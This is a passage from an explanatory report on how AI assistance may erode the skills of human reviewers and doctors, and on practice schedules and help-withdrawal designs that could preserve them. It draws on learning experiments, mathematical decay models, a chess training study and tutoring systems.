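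But feedback differs from assistance, because the people who got feedback every time still made each movement themselves before they learned how they had done. An engineer who opens the critic's list first skips the search. An experiment by Hagman, cited by Schmidt and Bjork, comes closer to this. People learned an arm position better by trying to reproduce it four times than by moving four times to a physical stop that marked it. The stop made every movement correct, so there was nothing to judge. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite also reported support for the guidance hypothesis in a study of physical guidance, *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*. The meta-analyses weaken the case for rationing feedback, but they leave open whether help that replaces the attempt harms learning more.

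### When a difficulty is undesirable

A difficulty helps learning only if overcoming it uses the processes that the person will need later. Slow software, for example, makes code review harder without teaching the engineer anything about bugs. *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (Bjork, 2016) says that many, "perhaps most", of the difficulties one can create for learners are not desirable. *How does AI affect how we learn* (Stone, 2025) compares an AI that does a student's work to a robot that lifts your weights for you at the gym. Bjork's claim is narrower than this comparison, which could suggest that effort itself produces the learning.

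Harder practice also helps only if the learner is capable of succeeding at it. Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70% of the passage on their first attempt. Landauer and Bjork's best schedule began with an easy test. Schmidt and Bjork mention that people with very little practice retain more if they learn one task at a time, and that mixing tasks helps only once they have practised more. The engineering freshmen who needed slow fading fit this pattern.

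Failure can still be useful if people then find out the right answer. The Bjorks cite experiments in which people learned more from studying material if they had first taken a test on it that they were bound to fail. Success can also be useful without feedback, as it was for the students who recalled the passages. But neither result suggests that people learn much when they fail and never find out the answer.

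The same thing can easily happen in unaided code review. Someone trying to recall a passage about sea otters usually knows that something is missing, but an engineer who overlooks a bug thinks the change is fine. If the bug causes trouble months later, people may not trace it back to the review. A day without the critic would then give the engineer practice but no chance to learn from the bugs they missed. The company could avoid this by running the critic in the background and showing its list after the engineer's verdict. The engineer still wouldn't learn about bugs that the critic also missed, which is another reason to practise on old changes with known bugs.

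### Reading images and reviewing code

None of these experiments tested doctors reading scans or engineers reviewing code. The closest to visual diagnosis is a 2008 study in which Kornell and Bjork showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists. People were better at identifying who made a new painting if they had seen the artists' work mixed together, though most believed seeing one artist at a time had worked better. The Bjorks suggest that mixing helped people notice how the styles differed.

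A radiologist who has to decide whether a mass is harmless or cancerous faces a similar problem, so training should probably mix the two kinds of case. But the people in Kornell and Bjork's study only had to say who made the painting in front of them. The experiment didn't test the earlier step of noticing a problem, such as a growth during an endoscopy or a fault in code under review.

The recall experiments are less like an overseer's work than the interleaving experiments are. In Roediger and Karpicke's final test, students wrote out the same passage they had practised, whereas a reviewer rarely sees the same change twice. Rohrer and Taylor tested people on new problems, and Kornell and Bjork tested them on new paintings, so there is better evidence that interleaving helps with cases people have not seen before.

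Researchers have also tried something close to delayed assistance with movement skills. Schmidt and Shapiro report that Hogan and Yanowitz asked some people to guess their own error after each attempt, before telling them the true figure. When the feedback stopped, these people kept performing almost perfectly, while those who had never guessed got much worse. But the guessers kept guessing during the test, and that may have been what helped them. Schmidt and Shapiro tested the effect of earlier guessing separately in an experiment with 64 students and found no reliable effect ten minutes after practice. There is therefore good evidence that making an attempt before seeing the answer helps people remember material, but much less evidence that it helps them become better at spotting their own errors.

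A lack of feedback can't by itself explain why the doctors' detection rate fell in the Polish colonoscopy study. Presumably nobody told them which growths they had missed on the days without AI, but they had worked under the same conditions for decades before the AI arrived. The lack of feedback could explain why so much unaided practice did not prevent a decline, if there was one. A hospital could test this by recording unaided procedures and afterwards showing a random half of the doctors their recordings with the AI's marks added.

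## How much unaided practice would keep a skill from decaying?

Nobody knows how much unaided practice an overseer needs, because nobody has measured how quickly an overseer's skill decays. In one simple mathematical model, the answer depends heavily on that rate. An engineer who wants to keep 80% of full skill could leave 71% of reviews to an AI if the skill decays slowly, but only 11% if it decays quickly.

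### A fixed share of tasks without AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a stream of similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. The model has four main quantities:

- $\theta$ is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect unaided work.
- $p$ is the delegation level, the share of tasks the person hands to the AI.
- $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill, on the same scale as the person's.
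- $\Delta$ is the strength of decay on delegated tasks, relative to learning on the others.

When the person works alone, feedback on mistakes raises their skill in proportion to the remaining gap, $1-\theta$. When they delegate, their skill drifts down in proportion to $\Delta\theta$. Averaged over all tasks, skill changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big].$$

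The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1. It affects how fast skill changes but not where it settles. If $p$ stays fixed, skill settles where learning and decay balance, so that the bracket is zero:

$$\theta_\infty = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

To find the largest delegation level that holds a target skill $\theta^*$, set $(1-p)(1-\theta^*) = \Delta p\,\theta^*$ and solve for $p$:

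$$p = \frac{1-\theta^*}{1-\theta^*+\Delta\theta^*}.$$

For a target of 0.8, this gives $0.2/(0.2+1.6)$, or 11%, if $\Delta = 2$, and $0.2/(0.2+0.08)$, or 71%, if $\Delta = 0.1$. Huang and Vishnoi use $\Delta = 2$ as their default, but only for illustration.

The table shows where skill settles at other delegation levels. The last column gives the average loss per task when the AI's skill is 0.9. The loss on a task is the squared shortfall from perfect work, so it is 0.01 when the AI does the task and 0.04 when a person with skill 0.8 does.

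| Share of tasks delegated | Skill if $\Delta = 2$ | Skill if $\Delta = 0.1$ | Average loss if $\Delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 11% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 71% | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.019 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.031 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

An engineer who reviews one change in twenty without the critic delegates 95% of the work. On that schedule, skill would fall to about a third of its full level even with slow decay. Skill would stay at 0.8 only if $\Delta$ were about 0.013 or less.

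The formula counts only the share of unaided tasks, not how they are spaced or mixed.

### What is a realistic decay rate?

The same formula also follows from a simpler description of learning and forgetting. In Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, practice closes the gap to full skill at a constant rate, and disuse shrinks skill at another constant rate. If a person switches often between working with and without AI, these rules give the same average skill as Huang and Vishnoi's formula, with $\Delta$ equal to the forgetting rate divided by the learning rate. This makes $\Delta$ easier to interpret:

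$$\Delta = \frac{\text{time for practice to close half the gap to full skill}}{\text{time for disuse to halve the skill}}.$$

A value of 2 means that people forget twice as fast as they learn, which seems pessimistic for a veteran. A value of 0.1 means that they forget a tenth as fast as they learn.

There is a lot of data on the forgetting rate in this ratio, though mostly for other kinds of skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, covers skills with a physical component. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills.

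Suppose a reviewer's skill also halves in 6.5 months of disuse. If a month of full-time practice closes half the gap to full skill, $\Delta$ is about 0.15, and the reviewer could delegate up to 62% of reviews while keeping their skill at 0.8. If closing half the gap takes 6.5 months, $\Delta$ is 1, and the reviewer could delegate only 20%. We therefore can't calculate how much practice people need from a decay curve alone, because the answer also depends on how quickly practice restores the skill.

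These half-lives may also underestimate how long experienced overseers keep their skills. The meta-analysis measures the loss of gains from initial training, and a skill built up over twenty years may last longer. It also covers people who have stopped using a skill, whereas an engineer who reads code with a critic's help still exercises part of it. The meta-analysis lists occasional opportunities to perform the skill as a possible influence on the rate of decay, and intermittently withdrawing AI assistance relies on that influence.

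### What does keeping the skill cost?

If the AI is better than the person, unaided work makes the results worse for now. With an AI skill of 0.9 and $\Delta = 0.1$, delegating everything gives an average loss of 0.010. Holding the person's skill at 0.8 means that they do 29% of the tasks themselves, so the average loss becomes

$$0.286 \times 0.04 + 0.714 \times 0.01 \approx 0.019.$$

With $\Delta = 2$, the person has to do 89% of the tasks, and the average loss nearly doubles to 0.037, which is still small.

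In return, the company has someone who can work when the AI is unavailable. In this model, a person who delegates everything eventually loses all their skill, so each task they then have to do alone has a loss of 1. With these numbers, the practice schedule reduces total loss if the AI is unavailable for more than about 0.9% of tasks when decay is slow, or 2.7% when it is fast. People probably keep some skill however little they practise, which would raise both thresholds. The calculation also leaves out the harder case in which the AI is wrong and nobody notices.

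A little practice can be worse than none. In the table, the average loss is highest at 95% delegation, where the engineer still does one task in twenty but practises too little to do it well. The loss falls at lower delegation levels. At 50%, the engineer is slightly more skilled than the AI, and the average loss is lower than if the AI did everything. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which more AI assistance can reduce long-run productivity, even when the AI is fully reliable, because workers develop less skill.

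This favorable result depends on the strong assumption that enough practice makes anyone perfect, and therefore better than the AI. If the AI is better than the person could ever become, the person will do every unaided task worse than the AI would, however much they practise. *Managing the Human Fallback* therefore treats engagement by workers who are less skilled than the AI as an investment that lowers output now and raises their skill later.

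The company could avoid most of the loss in quality by running the critic after the engineer has recorded a verdict. The main drawback of unaided practice would then be the time it takes.

### When people choose how much to delegate

So far the delegation level has been fixed, but people tend to use a tool more when it gives better results. Huang and Vishnoi add this with a second equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

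The bracket is the person's loss minus the AI's, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the person responds to the difference. Delegation rises when the AI is better than the person and falls when it is worse.

Together, the two equations describe a feedback loop. Someone who is worse than the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, while someone who is better delegates less and improves. The two stable outcomes are therefore full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

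Which one they reach depends on where they start. There is a balance point at which the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates

$$p^\dagger = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a},$$

which is the largest delegation level that would hold their skill at the AI's level. The balance is unstable, so any small disturbance sends the person towards one outcome or the other. A rising curve through this point separates the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. Beginners are near the low end of the curve, where even modest delegation leads to the low-skill outcome. This is a theoretical argument for keeping AI away from trainees until they have basic competence, as *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests.

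Better AI lowers the curve. If $\Delta = 2$ and the AI's skill is 0.5, a person whose skill is also 0.5 will keep improving as long as they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the same person will reach the high-skill outcome only if they start by delegating less than about 5%. People don't forget faster with the better AI, but they have a reason to delegate to it until they are much more skilled, and many never reach that level.

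Early results can hide the problem. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI, and adjusts their delegation in this way, will eventually do worse than they would have without AI. Until then they may do better with it, and in the simulations this period gets longer as the AI improves. The proof again assumes that the person would have overtaken the AI by practising alone.

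### Why a fixed schedule helps

Under a fixed schedule, the amount of practice a person gets doesn't depend on their results. If the engineer's skill drops during a long absence, they still do 29% of reviews alone when they return, and their skill climbs back to 0.8. If they could choose how many reviews to delegate, the drop would lead them to delegate more and practise less.

The schedule has to stay in force as long as the person's skill under it remains below the AI's. Suppose the company lifts it when the engineer has a skill of 0.8, delegates 71% of reviews and works with an AI whose skill is 0.9. The AI gives better results, so the engineer starts to delegate more. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the balance point is at 53% delegation, and the engineer is already above it. A few successful years on the schedule would therefore not show that the company can safely drop it.

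In Lambiotte's model, delegation can also spread through a group because people imitate more successful colleagues. A group of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work earns more than expert work, but once its members have lost their skills, it may keep relying on AI even when the AI is worth much less. In one simulation, the group kept relying on AI after a temporary doubling of the AI's value if the doubling lasted about 16 time units, or 16 weeks if people reconsider their use of AI weekly.

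In Lambiotte's model, whether a group can return to independent work depends on how quickly people relearn, while the forgetting rate affects how easily the group becomes dependent. The group also returns more easily when people stick with one way of working for longer, because those who work independently have time to regain their skill and others then copy them. Frigerio and colleagues find the same benefit but also a risk that the group divides into skilled people and dependent ones. That division might be acceptable for an organisation that only needs some competent reviewers in an emergency.

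### Changing the incentive to delegate

Instead of fixing a schedule, an organisation could try to change how people decide. Huang and Vishnoi analyse three ways to do this, all of which enlarge the set of starting positions that lead to full skill.

People could react more strongly to evidence that they do better than the AI. In the simulated example, they cut their delegation twice as fast whenever their own work is better. But this changes nothing while the AI does better, so it can't help someone who is already behind and would be of little use to an engineer whose AI critic finds more bugs than they do.

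Another option is to add a cost $\lambda$ to each delegated task, to represent the future value of practice. People then behave as if the AI were less skilled, with an apparent skill $\hat\theta_a$ given by

$$(1-\hat\theta_a)^2 = (1-\theta_a)^2 + \lambda.$$

With a penalty of 0.03 for asking for help, people treat an AI with skill 0.9 as if its skill were 0.8. The penalty does help people who are less skilled than the AI, but only if it is large enough. A puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues, in which people lost points for asking for help, gives weak evidence that such penalties work in practice.

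Finally, a teacher could penalise AI-written work. If the teacher detects a share $q$ of it and counts a loss of $1-\theta_a$ for each detected piece instead of $(1-\theta_a)^2$, the average loss on delegated work becomes

$$(1-q)(1-\theta_a)^2 + q(1-\theta_a).$$

For an AI with skill 0.9, catching one in three pieces of AI-assisted work has the same effect as the cost of 0.03. Punishing AI use may suit homework, but a company that gives its engineers an AI critic can hardly punish them for using it.

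People who overestimate the AI's skill delegate as if it were that good, and more of them end up in the low-skill outcome. Accurate information about the critic's errors might therefore reduce over-reliance, though it would not help when the critic really is better.

Some versions of the model are less bleak. If people learn from the AI's work while they delegate, those who delegate everything keep a skill of

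$$\frac{\beta\theta_a}{\beta+\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that learning. When $\beta$ equals $\Delta$, they keep half the AI's skill. An engineer who reads the critic's explanations may be closer to this case than to someone who simply hands the work over.

### Can people regain a lost skill?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more alarming claim, that once people have lost a skill they can hardly ever get it back. In their model, a person's capability $H$ changes with the delegation level, here written $D$, as

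$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is now the forgetting rate. Learning requires existing capability, so someone who has lost nearly everything learns slowly. The small number $\varepsilon$, set to 0.01, allows a little learning even from nothing.

The title refers to a sharp decline in simulated people's skill as AI improves. When AI capability was below 0.80, they kept more than 80% of their skill. At 0.85 they kept 59%, and at 0.90 only 16%. This threshold comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation. In the averaged equations, the high-skill outcome remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

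Their equation also implies a stricter limit for fixed schedules. With their baseline rates, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.03$, and ignoring $\varepsilon$, a person can keep a skill of 0.8 only by delegating at most 25% of tasks. If the person delegates more than 62.5%, skill falls almost to zero, whereas in Huang and Vishnoi's model any fixed amount of practice preserves some skill. The models differ on whether light practice helps because of their equations, not because of data.

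In a simulation by Park and colleagues, making people do 20% of tasks without AI left their skill at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without this practice. They report this as preserving "92% more capability", but it is still less than a third of full skill. Even 40% mandatory practice left people at 0.53.

In Park and colleagues' model, people who stop using the AI recover their skill about as fast as they lost it. Solving the model's equation with the AI removed gives about 92 time units to get from zero to half of full skill, and elsewhere in the paper they report recovery times of 28 to 78. Full delegation takes about 150 units to reduce full skill to 1%. Yet they also write that getting from zero to half of full skill takes about 2,000 units, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This doesn't follow from the model, because the 2,000 figure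 assumes that recovery stays at its slow initial rate, whereas learning speeds up as capability returns.

Recovery may be even faster in practice. Both this equation and Huang and Vishnoi's treat an expert who has lost a skill like a beginner at the same level, but people often relearn things faster than they first learned them. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 with lists of meaningless syllables. The Bjorks' distinction between storage and retrieval strength would explain it, because a memory can be hard to recall while much of its storage strength remains.

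Fast relearning would also reduce how much practice veterans need. The learning rate in $\Delta$ should then be their relearning rate, which makes $\Delta$ smaller and allows more delegation. But relearning syllables is very different from judging code. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that studies must separate what people retained from what they relearned, since someone who improves quickly during a test can appear never to have lost the skill. For overseers, a direct test would compare how long former experts and beginners take to reach the same standard.

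Relearning can't help people who never had the skill, such as new reviewers who have always used a critic. Park and colleagues' warning is therefore more plausible for organisations, whose experienced staff eventually leave, than for individuals. They recommend preserving training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

### Neither model is calibrated

Huang and Vishnoi say their model describes qualitative behaviour and is not calibrated to people. Their only worked estimate uses invented data, in which a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% over four periods while their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. This gives $\Delta \approx 2.4$.

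Park and colleagues claim to have calibrated their model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, but they base each forgetting rate on a single number. For education they use the 17% gap in exam scores from the Turkish trial, which doesn't show that students forgot anything. For medicine they use the Polish colonoscopy result and assume that the doctors used AI continuously for three months, although it was off for almost half of the procedures. For aviation they treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% fall in pilots' average skill. They also assume the learning rate in all four cases, so their estimates can't show how much practice would offset the forgetting.

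In a further test, the model closely fitted mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption standing in for delegation. But many other things also changed in those countries between 2003 and 2022. Delegation was also an input to this test, so a good fit can't show whether people slide into dependence by themselves.

To estimate $\Delta$ for real overseers, researchers would need to test them without AI at intervals. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking the change in unaided performance per unit of time:

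$$\frac{Q_H(t_2)-Q_H(t_1)}{t_2-t_1},$$

where $Q_H(t)$ is the person's score at time $t$ with the AI switched off. They have tried this measure only in simulations. Huang and Vishnoi add that the test tasks should be a random sample, because people who choose when to work alone may pick the easy cases.

Such tests need to be large. Suppose an engineer finds 60% of planted bugs in one test and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% in the next. It would need about 385 bugs in each test, far more than one engineer could reasonably review. The company would have to pool results across many reviewers, and the average decay rate could hide a few people who were losing their skill much faster. To learn how much practice helps, it would also have to randomly assign reviewers different amounts of unaided work.

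## What rule should decide when help is withdrawn and when it returns?

The most promising rule is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, then adjust the help based on how good those judgments are. Letting people ask for answers whenever they like looks much worse. In a 12-week chess experiment, players who could do this improved by 30%, compared with 64% for players who could not. But no trial has compared all the rules by how well people later perform without help.

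The rules differ mainly in the signal that changes the help. For the engineer with the AI critic, they might look like this:

| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| The clock | The critic's list appears ten minutes after the engineer opens a change |
| The person's request | The list appears when the engineer clicks a button |
| The person's success | The critic gives fewer hints after the engineer finds a bug and more after a miss |
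| The value of practice | The critic shows nothing on the kinds of bug where practice would help the engineer most |
| A first judgment | The list appears once the engineer has recorded a verdict |

A rule could also use what people say they know. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes that users declare their strong, mixed and weak subjects, and that the AI add more warnings outside the strong ones. Language models added warnings to one of 30 computing questions when given a computing expert's profile, and to all 30 when given a literature expert's. Models can evidently follow such a rule, but the test involved no human users. A declared profile also stays the same as the person's skill declines, so it is a poor guide to deskilling.

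### Locking the AI for ten minutes

Elapsed time is the simplest signal, but it did badly in the one good test of it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a paid test. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after reading for ten minutes without it.

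Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor, whom the researchers expected to do best, scored 0.13 above the text-only group, a difference that could be chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.066), so the evidence that waiting did harm is weak, but there is no sign that it helped. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor opened, while those who had it all along started slowly and asked more as they went.

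The students were reading a text that the tutor explained to them. As in the Middlebury trial, the AI had no practice problems to solve for them, so there was less independent work for a delay to protect. A delay might help more in code review, where the critic's list replaces the engineer's own search, but the engineer could still spend the ten minutes reading email instead of searching. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) proposes unlocking the AI only after an independent attempt, which would at least require some work before help arrives.

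### Letting people ask for answers

The chess experiment is the best evidence on what people do when they control the help they get. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited chess club members to train on a custom platform for 12 weeks. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the experiment had 216 participants, all with at least a year's training, who could earn bonuses of up to $150.

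In the experiment described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess engine set to their level. The platform alerted all players when a position contained an especially good move, without showing the move. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed. In one of the two conditions, players also had a button that revealed the best move and the idea behind it.

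Players with the button did better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. On the final tests, which everyone took without AI, players with the button had improved less than half as much as the others. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained weeks after training ended. Few trials of AI assistance have checked for a gap that long after training.

Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players used the button more over time, from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 by the last. Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made the games less rewarding. Learning suffered mostly from requests on positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, and little from requests on very easy or very hard ones. This pattern is less certain than the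 overall gap, because players chose when to ask.

Unlike the Turkish students with GPT Base, these players knew what was happening. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When Poulidis and colleagues asked players with the button what they wanted in future training, the most common answer, given by 40%, was no tips at all. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its senior reviewers will limit their own use of help.

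The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from letting players choose when to get help or from giving them complete solutions. The button did both, whereas the automatic alerts never gave a complete solution before a move. A button that offered only a hint might have done much less damage. Revealing moves to some players at times set by the platform could separate the two effects. For the engineer, though, choice and complete solutions usually come together, because the critic's full list is one click away.

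The study also had no randomised group without AI. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than players who had not joined the study, but people who sign up for 12 weeks of training may be keener to improve.

People may also ask for feedback on the wrong cases. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* found that 52,000 players on an online chess platform were far more likely to seek AI feedback after success than after failure. Yet their play improved after feedback on failures and got worse after feedback on successes. This is a reason to show a reviewer the critic's findings automatically after a miss.

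### CoMeT's ladder of support

Contingent support, which increases after failure and decreases after success, worked fairly well in tutoring systems that could mark every step. Applying this rule is harder for a conversational AI tutor, because the learner may ignore its question, change the program without replying, or write about something else. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes CoMeT, a programming tutor designed to apply the rule despite these difficulties.

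The designers first list each task's decision points, which are the choices that the program depends on. In a bus-fare calculator, for example, one decision is whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner gets stuck on a decision or asks CoMeT to write the code, help rises through three levels, or rungs:

1. CoMeT names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
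2. It asks again, with a specific hint that narrows the question.
3. It works through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the learner to apply the reasoning.

If the learner still makes no progress, CoMeT makes that one decision itself, explains it and moves on. Hou and colleagues call this a concession. If the learner does use the help, which they call take-up, CoMeT goes straight back to the first rung. With $r$ as the current rung, the rule is

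$$
r_{\text{next}} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the learner took up the help},\\
r+1 & \text{if CoMeT gave help and the learner did not take it up},\\
r & \text{otherwise},
\end{cases}
$$

and CoMeT concedes the decision when $r$ reaches 4. Asking for help and asking for finished code count towards the same total, so a learner can't restart the ladder by changing the request. A simple factual question gets a direct answer and leaves the rung unchanged.

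To detect take-up, CoMeT first checks the learner's words and work against patterns written for each decision. If these checks are inconclusive, a language model makes a one-word judgment, and in unclear cases a long enough message counts as take-up. The rule therefore tends to reduce help when take-up is uncertain.

Hou and colleagues tested CoMeT on 131 adults, who each did three Python tasks, using a different tutor for every task. One of the other tutors answered or built whatever the learner asked for. Another only asked questions, unless the learner gave up or had been stuck for many rounds.

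| | CoMeT | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the tutor gave away the full answer | 6% | 60% | 16% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's plan or code | 48% | 24% | 9% |
| Messages from the learner per session | 16.8 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Effort reported, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Frustration reported, out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

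Learners found that CoMeT took about as much effort as the question-only tutor but was less frustrating. CoMeT also wrote a good deal of code for them, usually in pieces. It can therefore write much of the code and still leave most decisions to the learner, which would suit an engineer who needs to practise judging code more than writing it.

The trial also produced unusually detailed evidence about when to reduce help. CoMeT reduced its help 551 times, and the researchers coded 515 of these reductions. Only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question, and most of the others followed a pasted plan or program. The researchers then checked whether each reduction had held, meaning that CoMeT did not later have to concede a decision that was still open when it reduced its help.

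CoMeT later conceded 28.8% of the open decisions after messages about the decision under discussion and 40.3% after messages about something else, a difference of 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 22.4). The depth of the message mattered less, with rates of 30.3% after a proper explanation and 20.4% after a bare claim that everything was fine. Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check whether the learner is addressing the right decision and pay less attention to how much they write.

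That conclusion is risky for overseers, because an engineer who has missed a bug also writes "it's fine." CoMeT concedes only after several more rounds of unsuccessful help, so a learner who says this and stops engaging may never reach a concession. The reduction in help would then appear to have held even if the learner had understood nothing.

The researchers did not test what learners could do later without CoMeT. Everyone took part in a single sitting, and the analysis included only people who had completed all three tasks. After using CoMeT, learners were slightly more confident that they could do the task alone, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

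The first rung, which names the decision, was enough in three in five of the rounds of help that learners took up. For code review, even that may be too much help, because noticing which question to ask is a large part of finding a bug. An engineer who is always asked "What happens if two requests arrive at once?" practises answering that question without learning to think of it.

### Withdrawing help where practice pays most

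CoMeT reacts to what the person has just done. Another approach is to estimate in advance where the person would learn the most from working alone. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teaching people to control vehicles that does this by comparing results with and without help.

The learner and an automated expert drive a car together, and $\alpha$ is the expert's share of control. For each state $s$, such as a position and speed on a racetrack, the method estimates

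$$
\text{expected reward from } s \text{ with help} - \text{expected reward from } s \text{ without help}.
$$

Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this difference becomes the state's learnability, $\phi(s)$. The expert's share of control then falls to

$$\alpha' = \alpha\,(1-\phi(s)).$$

If $\alpha$ is normally 0.8, the expert keeps 60% of the control where learnability is 0.25, but only 20% where it is 0.75. The method also steers learners towards states with high learnability by comparing several possible paths and picking the one with the best combined score for learnability and task performance. This gives learners more practice on difficult corners while still taking lap performance into account.

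Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people in a driving simulator. Thirty learned to race and 30 learned to parallel park. They split each group evenly among the new method, ordinary shared control and practice alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

In racing, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary shared control, but they improved most in the group that practised alone. The new method did better than practice alone on smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving, and it led to fewer than half as many collisions during practice. In parking, its clearest benefit was on starting angles that learners had not practised. It again led to fewer practice collisions than working alone, though ordinary shared control led to even fewer.

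These results are promising for tasks where mistakes during practice have serious consequences, but each group had only ten people and the final test came immediately after practice. The trials also didn't test fading over time. The researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed, so the help varied with the car's position and speed but did not shrink as a driver improved.

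The formula could also go wrong with an AI critic, because it gives a low score to cases that are too hard only if help doesn't improve the person's performance on them. Suppose the engineer alone finds 90% of simple input errors, 50% of timing bugs and 5% of cryptographic flaws, and the critic raises all three rates to 95%. The differences are 5, 45 and 90 percentage points, so the formula would withdraw help most on cryptography, where the engineer would mostly fail. The chess results suggest withdrawing it mainly on the timing bugs, which are difficult but within reach. A company could do this by withdrawing help on the kinds of bug that the engineer finds perhaps 40% to 80% of the time alone.

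Any such estimate needs results from unaided work. In their puzzle experiment with priced help, Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase, when some had AI, to predict how well they would do alone at the end. On average, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had used AI and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. A rule that treats success with the critic as evidence of skill would therefore tend to withdraw help too early.

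### Judging first, then seeing the AI's view

With delayed assistance, people produce an unaided result on every case. It is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts people's automatic acceptance of a suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Some had to choose first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds to see the suggestion, and some had to click to see it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace.

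| | No AI | AI shown at once | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs made people much better at resisting wrong advice without significantly changing overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people with no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that choosing first works better than waiting. If the people who chose first ended up near the combined figure for the three designs, many of them must have picked the right ingredient and then switched to the AI's wrong one. A company that uses delayed assistance should therefore record people's first verdicts and ask for a reason when someone changes theirs.

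The designs also take time, since waiting adds 30 seconds and choosing first takes as long as a real attempt. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the AI at once, though they were not significantly less willing to use them often. Across the designs, people tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more, so user satisfaction would be a bad way to choose between them.

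Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. People who enjoy such thinking gained more on the complete task, but both groups gained about equally at spotting the right ingredient.

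An organisation could stop people from abandoning correct judgments by not asking them to revise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a human and an AI judge each case independently, and a second human decides the cases on which they disagree. In every dataset the paper examined, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The paper attributes the advantage to people's difficulty in telling good AI advice from bad. The arrangement requires a second person's time for each disagreement.

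Radiologists have long used "second-reader" software in a similar way. The radiologist reads the whole image alone before the software shows its marks. This takes longer than reading with the marks on from the start, but the radiologist still practises searching on every image.

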